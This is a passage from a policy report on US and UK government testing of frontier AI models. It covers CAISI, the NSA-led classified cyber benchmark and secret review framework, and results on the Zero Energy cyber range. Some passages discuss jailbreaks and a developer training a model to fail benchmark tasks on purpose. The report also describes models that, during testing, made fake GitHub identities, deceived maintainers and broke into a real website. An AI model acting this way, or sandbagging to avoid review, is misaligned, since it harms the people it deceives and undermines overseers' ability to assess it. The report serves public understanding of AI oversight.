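Companies choose whether to sign the agreements, and the centre can recommend changes to a model but not require them. NIST calls such changes "voluntary product improvements". Its announcement mentions no minimum period of access, no duty to wait for the results before release and no penalty for withholding a model. NIST attributes the renegotiation to directives from Lutnick and to the AI Action Plan, the administration's strategy of July 2025, but doesn't explain which terms changed. The public therefore can't tell whether the companies now have more or fewer obligations to the government than they did under Biden.

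By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month since the first agreements, or nearly four a month if the count began with the renaming in June 2025, and either rate is respectable for a young office. The total includes tests done both before and after release, and NIST doesn't break it down by company or type of threat. NIST also doesn't say how often developers changed a model because of what the testers found, which would be a better measure of the centre's influence than the number of tests.

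The centre has privileged access to the companies' models, which is one sign of a separate security track. The access extends to unusually sensitive versions of the models, but it depends on the companies' consent.

### Staff, money and directors

In its recruitment notice, NIST described the centre as "a startup within government", with offices in San Francisco and Washington. It sought software engineers, AI researchers, biologists and specialists in cyber and biosecurity. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*, another machine-written source, lists six technical teams as of April 2026, including one for chemistry and biology and one for cyber. If that is right, only some of the teams work mainly on the threats in the mandate, while others work on the security of AI agents and on AI in everyday applications.

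NIST's descriptions of the centre give neither a headcount nor a budget, while the British institute publishes both. The American institute reportedly started with $10 million, well under a fifth of the British institute's current yearly funding, though comparing a first budget with a mature one favours the British institute.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Chris Fall took over in April 2026 and had resigned by 20 July. His career was in government science, much of it for defence, rather than in intelligence. He had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science, held several posts at the Office of Naval Research and worked at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. In an earlier White House job he was the lead for national security and international affairs. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce official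 described the appointment as interim from the outset. Arvind Raman became acting head while remaining director of NIST.

In July officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks. Nearly four months later, Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026) reported that the centre still had no head, had stopped issuing reports and was moving closer to the White House. Critics feared that the centre would soften its warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons to suit the technology industry. The claim about reports needs some qualification, since the centre had co-written the incident guidance only weeks before. But the vacancy was a weakness, because an acting director with another large job has little time to argue with a company or the NSA over an awkward result.

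The centre's legal position is also weak. NIST traces the centre's role to a decision by Lutnick and its seventeen assignments to Trump's AI Action Plan, and cites no Act of Congress that set it up. Lutnick re-established the old institute with a new mandate by announcing it, and a later secretary could presumably do the same. A statute didn't save the Homeland Security office, and the centre doesn't appear to have one.

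### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, five days after his order on terminology, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI. The announcement came shortly after Trump met the heads of the largest American AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The meeting produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an understanding about the companies' responsibilities to the public, and the Force would build on that accord.

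Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* names its four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence;
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;
- Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon;
- Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office.

The four report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Giella describes Clayton as the group's leader. None of them comes from NIST or the Commerce Department, the centre's parent department.

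The Force will coordinate the government's dealings with AI developers, which overlaps with the centre's role because Lutnick had made it their main point of contact. The two roles could be compatible if the Force handles policy and the centre handles the technical side of testing. But a chief executive with a serious problem now has a reason to go to people who report directly to the president rather than to the centre's acting head at NIST, who is several levels below them.

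The decision to leave Commerce out of the Force's leadership followed a pattern. In June, Trump's executive order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, had put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of designing a framework for the secure release of frontier models. Together, the two decisions are better evidence for the rival reading than anything in the British case, because they show the White House giving the larger decisions to an intelligence chief, defence officials and its own staff while the centre measures what models can do.

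Still, Trump's announcement gave the Force no laboratory and no stated power to block a model. Its leaders will need somebody to tell them what a new model can do. The centre has the agreements and experience for that work, and the NSA might too.

The Force, too, covers more than security. Ferguson's commission is the main federal consumer-protection agency, and the Force must also deal with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Trump has put an official responsible for everyday harms in the same four-person leadership group as the head of American intelligence. If the four work as a team, the Force would be a natural place to handle a problem such as AI-assisted fraud on behalf of a hostile state. The United States would then be dealing with everyday harms and security threats together among senior officials, while separating them in its testing laboratories.

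## How does classified testing work, and what does secrecy cost?

In classified testing, testers use secret threat information, secret questions or secure government facilities, and only people with a security clearance see the full results. Testers doing unclassified work also keep some questions private, because published questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, which can then repeat memorized answers. An institute can later publish a question it kept private, but only the state can release classified material, and a tester who shows it to an uncleared colleague may go to prison.

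### Why some tests are secret

A good test question can itself be dangerous. Testers learn more about whether a model could help someone grow a lethal bacterium by asking about the points where skilled people get stuck than by asking textbook questions, which a student with a search engine could answer. The marking scheme has to contain the solutions, so a hundred such questions with answers would make a useful troubleshooting guide for someone trying to make the weapon.

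Intelligence can improve the questions further. If an informant reports that a terrorist group keeps failing at one stage of making a poison, a test of that stage is more useful than a general chemistry exam. But a member of the group who read the test might recognise the problem and realise that the group had an informant.

Attackers could also use the results to choose a model. A report that one model writes working attack code far more often than its rivals would interest both hospital security staff and ransomware gangs. And if a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software during a test, attackers who learn of the flaw could exploit it until the software's maker fixes it.

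Secrecy is needed much longer in some fields than in others. There is little reason to hide a software flaw once users have installed the fix, but a method for growing a pathogen stays dangerous for decades. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because the Atomic Energy Act makes information about their design secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private person. A company that wants to know whether its model can design a warhead therefore needs help from people who are legally allowed to know what a correct design looks like.

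### Who tests what in the United States

President Biden divided AI testing among several agencies in a national security memorandum of October 2024. He made the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) the companies' main contact for voluntary testing and told it to try to test at least two frontier models before release. The NSA was to develop fast classified tests of how much a model could help with cyberattacks. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear stockpile, was to lead testing for nuclear and radiological weapons risks. For biological and chemical weapons, Biden asked only for a roadmap towards future classified tests.

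This left the institute with access to unreleased models but little of the classified information held by the security agencies, which had few such models themselves. In November 2024 the institute set up the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to bring the models and the classified information together. The first members came from the Department of Defense (including the NSA), the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. A weapons scientist at a national laboratory could now help test a model that the institute had obtained, without the laboratory needing its own agreement with the developer.

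NIST's current mandate for CAISI is to lead unclassified evaluations. CAISI's staff can take part in classified work under the company agreements, but the mandate doesn't put them in charge of it.

Trump issued his own memorandum on AI and national security, NSPM-11, in early June 2026 (the law firm Paul, Weiss dates it 5 June). It mainly concerns the AI that security agencies use themselves. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes it as directing these agencies to adopt AI faster but test it rigorously first. Testing a model before soldiers rely on it differs from testing whether a terrorist could exploit it, though the same laboratories might do both.

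### A nuclear filter built from secret knowledge

The best-documented product of classified testing is a filter the NNSA built with Anthropic for conversations about nuclear weapons. They began in 2024 by running Anthropic's Claude in a top-secret computing environment, where government specialists could ask it questions that nobody could lawfully ask the public version.

The NNSA and Anthropic then wanted a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmless or worrying. The NNSA could not share its secrets with Anthropic, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations with the government. To get around the first problem, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy low enough for Anthropic's staff to use. The list had to distinguish, for example, a student's question about how reactors work from an attempt to work out part of a bomb.

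For the other half, Anthropic generated several hundred artificial conversations, some harmful and some innocent. The classifier labelled them, NNSA specialists compared its labels with their own, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier's instructions. In results Anthropic published in August 2025, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful conversations and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of about 96 percent.

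These are good results for a first test, but they are weaker evidence about everyday use than they seem. The two figures together imply that roughly three-quarters of the test conversations were harmful. Among real users the proportion must be tiny, so false alarms matter much more. If the test included 100 innocent conversations and the classifier flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 percent, or 30,000 mistakes in a million innocent conversations about nuclear subjects. Anthropic did find false alarms when it deployed the classifier. After events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news, and a second automated review had to identify the false alarms.

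The filter shows that a government can use secret knowledge without publishing it or giving all of it to a company. But outsiders can't check the list of warning signs. If the NNSA left an unusual route to a weapon off the list, the artificial conversations would probably leave it out too, and the classifier would still score 96 percent.

### What is public about British testing

Britain has published much less about how its classified testing works. Ministers have named Dstl, the NCSC and the Home Office as partners, and the institute's founders argued that it should be state-run so that it could have access to secret knowledge. The institute therefore presumably uses some. But no public document sets out which tests are classified, how many of the institute's staff can see them, whether GCHQ runs separate tests, or whether an intelligence agency can stop the institute from publishing a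 result.

The institute has nonetheless published a good deal. In early 2024 it said it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the results. That May it released scores for five large models, identified only by colour names such as Red and Purple, on tests that included chemistry and biology. Anonymity let readers see what leading models could do without showing them which one to choose for an attack. It also spared the companies embarrassment, which is a weaker reason for withholding the names. Since then the institute has published reports on named models and on general trends.

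Britain has therefore managed to combine close ties to defence and intelligence with regular publication. Nobody outside can judge how much it holds back.

### Section 3 of Trump's order, step by step

In June 2026 Trump used section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) to give the American side a formal chain of command, at least for cyberattacks.

**Building the test.** The Treasury, defence and homeland security secretaries had 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The defence secretary was to act through the director of the NSA, and the homeland security secretary through the director of CISA. The three secretaries had to consult the president's science adviser, the commerce secretary (through the director of NIST) and the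 White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director, who coordinates federal cybersecurity policy).

The director of the NSA decides which models are covered. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, other defence officials. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is guaranteed consultation on how to build the test, but not on whether a particular model is covered.

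Ropes & Gray, another law firm, says the NSA leads the group that builds the benchmark. Formally, the three departments are equals at that stage, and the NSA's special position comes from its director's power to decide. The difference could matter if the Treasury or CISA thought the threshold was wrong.

**Giving the government access.** The same group had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead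 over China.

The 30 days come before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", so the public may have to wait much longer. Many accounts wrongly describe them as a period before public release.

The developer and the government together choose trusted partners to receive the model early, so that defenders can find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers can use the same model. Trump's order includes no criteria for choosing these partners.

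The section ends by stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is a smaller concession than it seems because, as Just Security points out, the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without authority from Congress, and the order invokes none.

The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would stay below the threshold. General-purpose models that improve at one technical subject often improve at others, so a model that is very good at biology would probably be decent at hacking too. But this happens to result from how companies now train models, and it would be unwise to rely on it. Almost two years after Biden asked only for a roadmap for classified biological tests, Trump's order still didn't require such tests.

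Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, disputes that the system is voluntary. "You can decline the program," he wrote, according to Breaking Defense. "You can't decline the label." He is right about models already on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer. But the agency can hardly run a benchmark on an unreleased closed model until the developer provides access, so a developer can delay the label for a while by withholding it.

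The order is the clearest evidence so far for the rival interpretation. Under it, the director of an intelligence agency judges which models are dangerous, using a test that his agency helped build and that the public can't see. CAISI can supply expertise, but its findings do not bind him.

### A framework that companies could read but not copy

The administration finished the voluntary framework on time, at the start of August 2026, but declined to publish it. Trump's order required secrecy only for the benchmark and the threshold, so many observers had expected to read the rest. A White House official told Axios that the administration was not obliged to broadcast things "just because things are unclassified" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

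On 4 August, officials walked companies through the framework at the White House. Most of what is publicly known about its contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people who attended the meetings or heard about them. A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either phrase. Officials from several offices take part in the review, and the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. The framework excludes open models and specifies that it does not restrict them after release.

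This definition differs from the one in Trump's order, whose threshold depends on cyber skill alone. "National security risks" could include help with a pathogen. Officials may have widened the system to cover biology without saying so, or they may have worded the definition loosely. In a second *Scoop* (2026), from September, one source told Axios that the definition amounts to telling companies that they know a new frontier model when they make one.

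According to the second article, the companies had sent in corrections to a draft of the rules, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version, so some were working from memory. The final version contained no procedure for telling the public about incidents that a model causes before release. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and people were asking for such a procedure.

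The secrecy also extends to a company's own staff, who would have limited access to the model during the 30 days, according to the first *Scoop*. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, highlights this detail because people had said that many earlier proposals for governing AI overlooked companies' own use of unreleased models. But officials asked for models as close to release as possible, so much of that use might be over before the limits began. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has argued that developers should have to disclose any system at or above the state of the art, whatever its stage of development.

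Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. According to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group's reasons were that nobody outside the process knew what the framework contained, which companies had joined or what legal authority it rested on. The government soon released 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus obtained them and judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

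The more important answer came on 30 October, when the government withheld everything it had found in the remaining categories. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The refusal came with an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. It lists 30 records, totalling 60 pages:

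- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government offers as its record of the legal authority for the framework;
- 28 messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before release.

The messages about partners begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. This means officials were already approving early users before they had finished writing the system's rules, which the government had not announced.

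The government's reasons for withholding the framework are hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. One reason is an exemption for properly classified national-security information, and the government warns in its letter of "grave damage" from disclosure. Either parts of the framework were classified all along, or somebody classified them later. The government also claims commercial confidentiality for the lists of partners, because it derived them from the companies' customer lists. That is a reasonable ground for withholding partners' names, but it doesn't explain why the criteria for choosing them should be secret.

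### One model's route to release

An invented case shows how little of this an outsider would see. A company called Marlow AI has built a closed model, Kestrel, that turns out to be very good at breaking into networks, and the company decides to cooperate fully. The steps below follow the order, and the details of the review come from the accounts that Axios obtained.

| Date | What happens | What the public sees |
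|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Marlow finishes training and finds that Kestrel can write working attack code. | Nothing, unless Marlow announces it. |
| 5 March | Marlow asks the government whether Kestrel is covered. | Nothing. |
| 12 March | Government testers run the benchmark. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides that Kestrel is covered. | Nothing. The questions, score and threshold are classified. |
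| 15 March to 14 April | Officials from several agencies examine the model in a secure environment. | Nothing. |
| Early April | Marlow and the government agree on 40 trusted partners, including banks and water companies. | Nothing official. A partner might mention it. |
| 14 April | The partners start using Kestrel to find flaws in their systems. | Perhaps an unusual number of software repairs. |
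| 20 May | Marlow releases Kestrel to everyone. | The model, and whatever Marlow chooses to publish about its tests. |

Only the last step has to be public. CAISI might also have tested Kestrel in March under a separate agreement, and that report might stay private too. If the NSA had decided that Kestrel fell below the threshold, the public would have seen even less, and nobody outside could have known whether the model was harmless or the test was wrong.

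A real case from that summer, before the framework was complete, was more visible because OpenAI talked about it. The company announced that, at the government's request, it was starting GPT-5.6 with a preview for a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The public learned of the delay and roughly how long it lasted, but not what the testers had found or what had changed by the end. A company with more to hide might have described the same delay as a staged launch.

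### The order to stop publishing

CAISI had been the most open part of the American system. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

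Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June. In a letter published by Senator Budd's office (2026), he asked Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published." Budd praised the NSA's expertise and did not oppose a role for the agency. He argued that published findings help other researchers and companies improve their tests. He also pointed out that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in its models.

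This is a practical argument from someone who wants the United States to outcompete China. A classified report about a weakness in DeepSeek's models can't help a small software company decide whether to use them.

Since then, CAISI's NIST news page has added an item on GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. It has also added the October guidance on incidents and a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. None of these assesses an American model. The pause was supposed to last while officials implemented the order, but CAISI has not visibly resumed reporting on American products since the framework was finished in August.

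CAISI publishes different amounts about American and Chinese models partly because of how it gets them. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model, so CAISI owes its developer no confidentiality. An unreleased American model arrives under an agreement, and its developer would be less willing to supply the next one if CAISI published the results. But CAISI's job of promoting American AI also gives it a reason to publish less about American models, and readers can't tell from the pattern of publication which motive matters more.

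The draft guide is a good example of what can safely be public. It covers how to measure uplift, and outsiders can criticise a method without seeing any dangerous questions. If they find a mistake, the people running secret tests can correct it in their own work too.

### How much of the secrecy is necessary?

The case for a secret benchmark is strong. Secrecy protects dangerous knowledge and makes the test harder to cheat. Suppose a model counts as covered if it solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks. A developer that knew the tasks and wanted to avoid a review could train the model to fail enough of them to fall below 60, and the NSA would underestimate the model's skill. The review also needs some confidentiality, because a developer won't hand over an unreleased product if a competitor might read about it.

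Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, accepts most of this, but in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) she objects to secrecy about the procedure. She compares classified testing with export controls, under which the government has long published technical thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. A company could tell from the threshold whether the rules applied to its product.

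The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because an engineer can read the length of a key from the product's design, but nobody knows how well a model can hack until somebody tests it. The amount of computing used in training would be easier to publish, and earlier rules used it. De Mooy would use it only as a first screen, because more efficient methods let developers get the same abilities from less computing, and further training can make a model more capable without crossing a computing threshold. Officials could also describe dangerous abilities in words. "Can break into a well-defended company network without human help" is less exact than a key length, but a developer could plan around it and an attacker would learn nothing new.

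Her other proposals would reduce secrecy only slightly and would not reveal any test questions. They include a written explanation when a developer's model is restricted, a route of appeal, yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed and for how long, and prompt notice when a review leads to a restriction. She also wants release to be the default when the review period runs out.

The most serious problem with the present secrecy is that nobody outside can catch a mistake. If the benchmark covered only attacks on ordinary office networks, for example, it would miss a new model that was mediocre at those but excellent at attacking the control systems of power stations. The NSA would place the model below the threshold, and the developer would release it without a review. A specialist at an electricity company might quickly spot the gap if she knew what the test covered.

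The NSA also has its own interest in the results. It protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones to gather intelligence, and a model that finds unknown flaws helps with both. Trump's order partly addresses this by making access subject to "use" requirements. Those requirements are supposed to be in the framework, so the public can't tell whether the agency may use a company's unreleased model for spying. There is no public evidence that it has.

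Objections to the secrecy come from across the political spectrum. Nolan's article quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", and Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, who wants a civilian agency to do the work, where people can see and question it. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy also favours large companies. They had seen the framework, while officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. A large company could therefore prepare for a review that its smaller rivals might not know how to request.

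Excluding open-weight models from the review saves their developers time, but some developers told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that look government-approved. The exclusion is also odd as security policy, since the Chinese models that most worry Washington are open-weight. A voluntary review would do little about those models anyway, because their developers would be unlikely to send them to the NSA.

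America's allies also have reasons to worry. Sources told Axios that it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, and the British government did not respond to questions (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The answer matters to Britain's institute because the White House had asked companies to keep new models from the institute's testers, and nobody there could check that request against published rules. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes decisions about who may use these models as moving quietly out of open politics. According to Ropes & Gray, a non-American company might also alarm its own government by submitting a model to an American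 intelligence agency.

On balance, the government has good reasons to hide the test questions, the detailed scores and the intelligence behind them. It has given much weaker reasons for hiding how long a review may last, what a trusted partner must do to qualify, or whether a developer can appeal. Publishing these rules would also help protect the secrets, since people who can see the procedure have less reason to press for the rest.

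### Would outside assessors help?

The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that works on science policy, has proposed putting another organisation between the developers and the NSA. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation objects that the NSA's director helps to set the standard and then decides who meets it, with nobody outside to catch errors.

The federation wants the Department of Defense to appoint independent assessors from the federally funded research and development centres. These are private or university-run laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by MITRE. They already have secure buildings and staff who understand both AI and cyberattacks. Their contracts restrict outside work, so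 they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, the federal programme in which outside assessors check cloud services before agencies use them.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA, which is the easier half of the plan. A water company could then find out how to qualify, and a rejected applicant could cite the criteria. Publishing them would also give NIST, CAISI's parent agency, a formal role in a process where it currently has only a right to be consulted.

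The proposed assessors would improve the technical work. A second team might notice that the benchmark left out power stations, or that testers had given the model too little time. The assessors would hold clearances, so the plan is compatible with secrecy. It would add time and expense to a review that can last at most 30 days, though the federation thinks existing contracts and facilities would keep this manageable.

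The assessors would be much less independent of the government than of the companies. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already pays for much of their work. A laboratory that relied on the department for its next contract might hesitate to tell the NSA's director that he had misjudged an important model. If it did, he could overrule it, and the disagreement would remain classified.

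Congress could reduce that weakness without publishing anything sensitive. It could require the assessors to send their disagreements with the NSA to its intelligence committees, whose members can read classified reports, and protect the assessors from losing contracts for doing so. It could also ask for a yearly public count of the cases in which the NSA rejected their advice. The federation's plan would then provide a check on the NSA as well as a second opinion for it, but it would still cover only cyber capability unless the benchmark also changed.

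## What have the tests shown about catastrophic misuse?

The best AI models can now break into a fairly well-defended simulated company network without human help. UK AISI published that result in December 2026, and it is the strongest public finding so far about catastrophic misuse. The evidence on chemical and biological weapons is more limited. Models can explain much of the relevant science and often do, but the published tests don't show how much that would help someone trying to make a weapon.

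### Four kinds of test

The cheapest test is a set of questions or short tasks with known answers. Testers can give a model hundreds of them and compare its score with those of other models or human experts. A good score shows that the model has certain knowledge or can do certain short tasks, but not that it can complete 30 such tasks in sequence or that a person could use its answers.

Human uplift studies, such as the imagined trial with a mock hospital network, come closest to measuring danger because they test what people can do with a model's answers. But they are slow, and small ones can easily mislead. In that trial, eight of the 20 volunteers with the model broke in, compared with three of the 20 without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 15 percent of the time. Convincing results need more volunteers, and while researchers recruit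 and train them, developers may release a better model.

Testers can study cyberattacks without volunteers. They build a simulated network, known as a cyber range, and give the model a goal inside it. The model has to plan, chain many steps together and recover when one fails. The test shows whether the model can carry out a whole attack alone, but only against the defences the builders included.

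In a safeguard test, specialists try to make a model help with something it should refuse. A technique that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests. Finding a jailbreak proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that they can't be, since someone with more time or a better idea might still succeed.

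### The Zero Energy network

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes an earlier range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But the network had weak defences, and its builders had deliberately included a way in for the models to find.

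Zero Energy was supposed to be much harder. It imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The builders followed many standard defensive practices and did not plant a way in, so a model had to find one itself.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while an older one never did. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

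| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five hours in the headline was the time taken by GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Some press coverage compared this with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the time needed to build a test doesn't show how long human attackers would need to pass it.

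Twelve runs is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were 75 percent, it would succeed in all 12 runs only about 3 percent of the time. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, are less conclusive. UK AISI accepts that the model might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

How the two newer models worked seems to have surprised the testers as much as the score. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that his team had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

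UK AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results measure what the models can do, and an ordinary customer would get much less help. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told the Guardian that it later launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on its scale of dangerous capabilities, and UK AISI's results support that rating.

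### From a simulated network to a real one

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders. In a real company, staff would have time to notice a 15-hour attack. UK AISI's test therefore couldn't show whether the models would escape detection, keep their access or do real damage on a live network.

A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the testers had intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence about what a model can do inside a network than about whether it can get in. The institute plans to test the two stages separately in the next version. The simulated company had no cloud systems or real employees, which left an attacker fewer openings but also less to search through.

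These differences make it hard to infer real-world risk from the result, though UK AISI regards it as "a floor, not a ceiling" on the models' abilities. The institute was more cautious about Mythos Preview in the spring, when it could not "say for sure" whether that model could attack well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Zero Energy partly resolves that question because its defences were much better, but it still had no active defenders.

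Irregular, a private company that tests models for developers, has published some evidence on the missing part. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in all of the short network-attack challenges, compared with 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored 100 percent against 85 in finding and exploiting software flaws. The two models were almost level in evading detection, at 52 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

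Irregular's scores also show why short tasks are a poor substitute for a whole network. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost as high as GPT-6 Astra on the network-attack challenges, with both above 90 percent, but Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The challenges were too easy to reveal a large difference between the two models.

Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This result is less alarming than UK AISI's for the same model. The head start in Zero Energy may explain some of the difference, as may the choice of targets, since the two testers may define a hardened network differently.

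Models have also attacked real systems by accident, which is in some ways better evidence than the simulations. During UK AISI's testing, models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and deceived people who maintain projects there. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute worked with GitHub to clean up and notify the users involved. In a separate test, Irregular mistakenly gave OpenAI models internet access, and the models broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company they were supposed to attack.

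Most of the summer's accidents involved basic techniques, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). They therefore show that models can get into real systems with careless security, but not that models can defeat good defenders. Many organisations do have careless security, though. A hospital with an old server and no security staff at night, for example, would be more like The Last Ones than Zero Energy.

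### How soon could anyone run such a model?

Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so how long these models take to catch up with closed ones matters a great deal. UK AISI estimates that they take four to seven months to catch up in cyber skills, based on two kinds of test.

The shorter figure comes from 70 separate hacking tasks. A data analyst with little security training might manage the easiest, while eight usually require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

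The longer figure comes from The Last Ones, where each model's result is an average of ten runs. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It is also unclear why the models stalled. They may have lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long job.

At list prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either of Anthropic's Opus models, compared with $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's. The extra attempts would help if the DeepSeek model's failures were partly bad luck, but not if it stalled at the same step every time.

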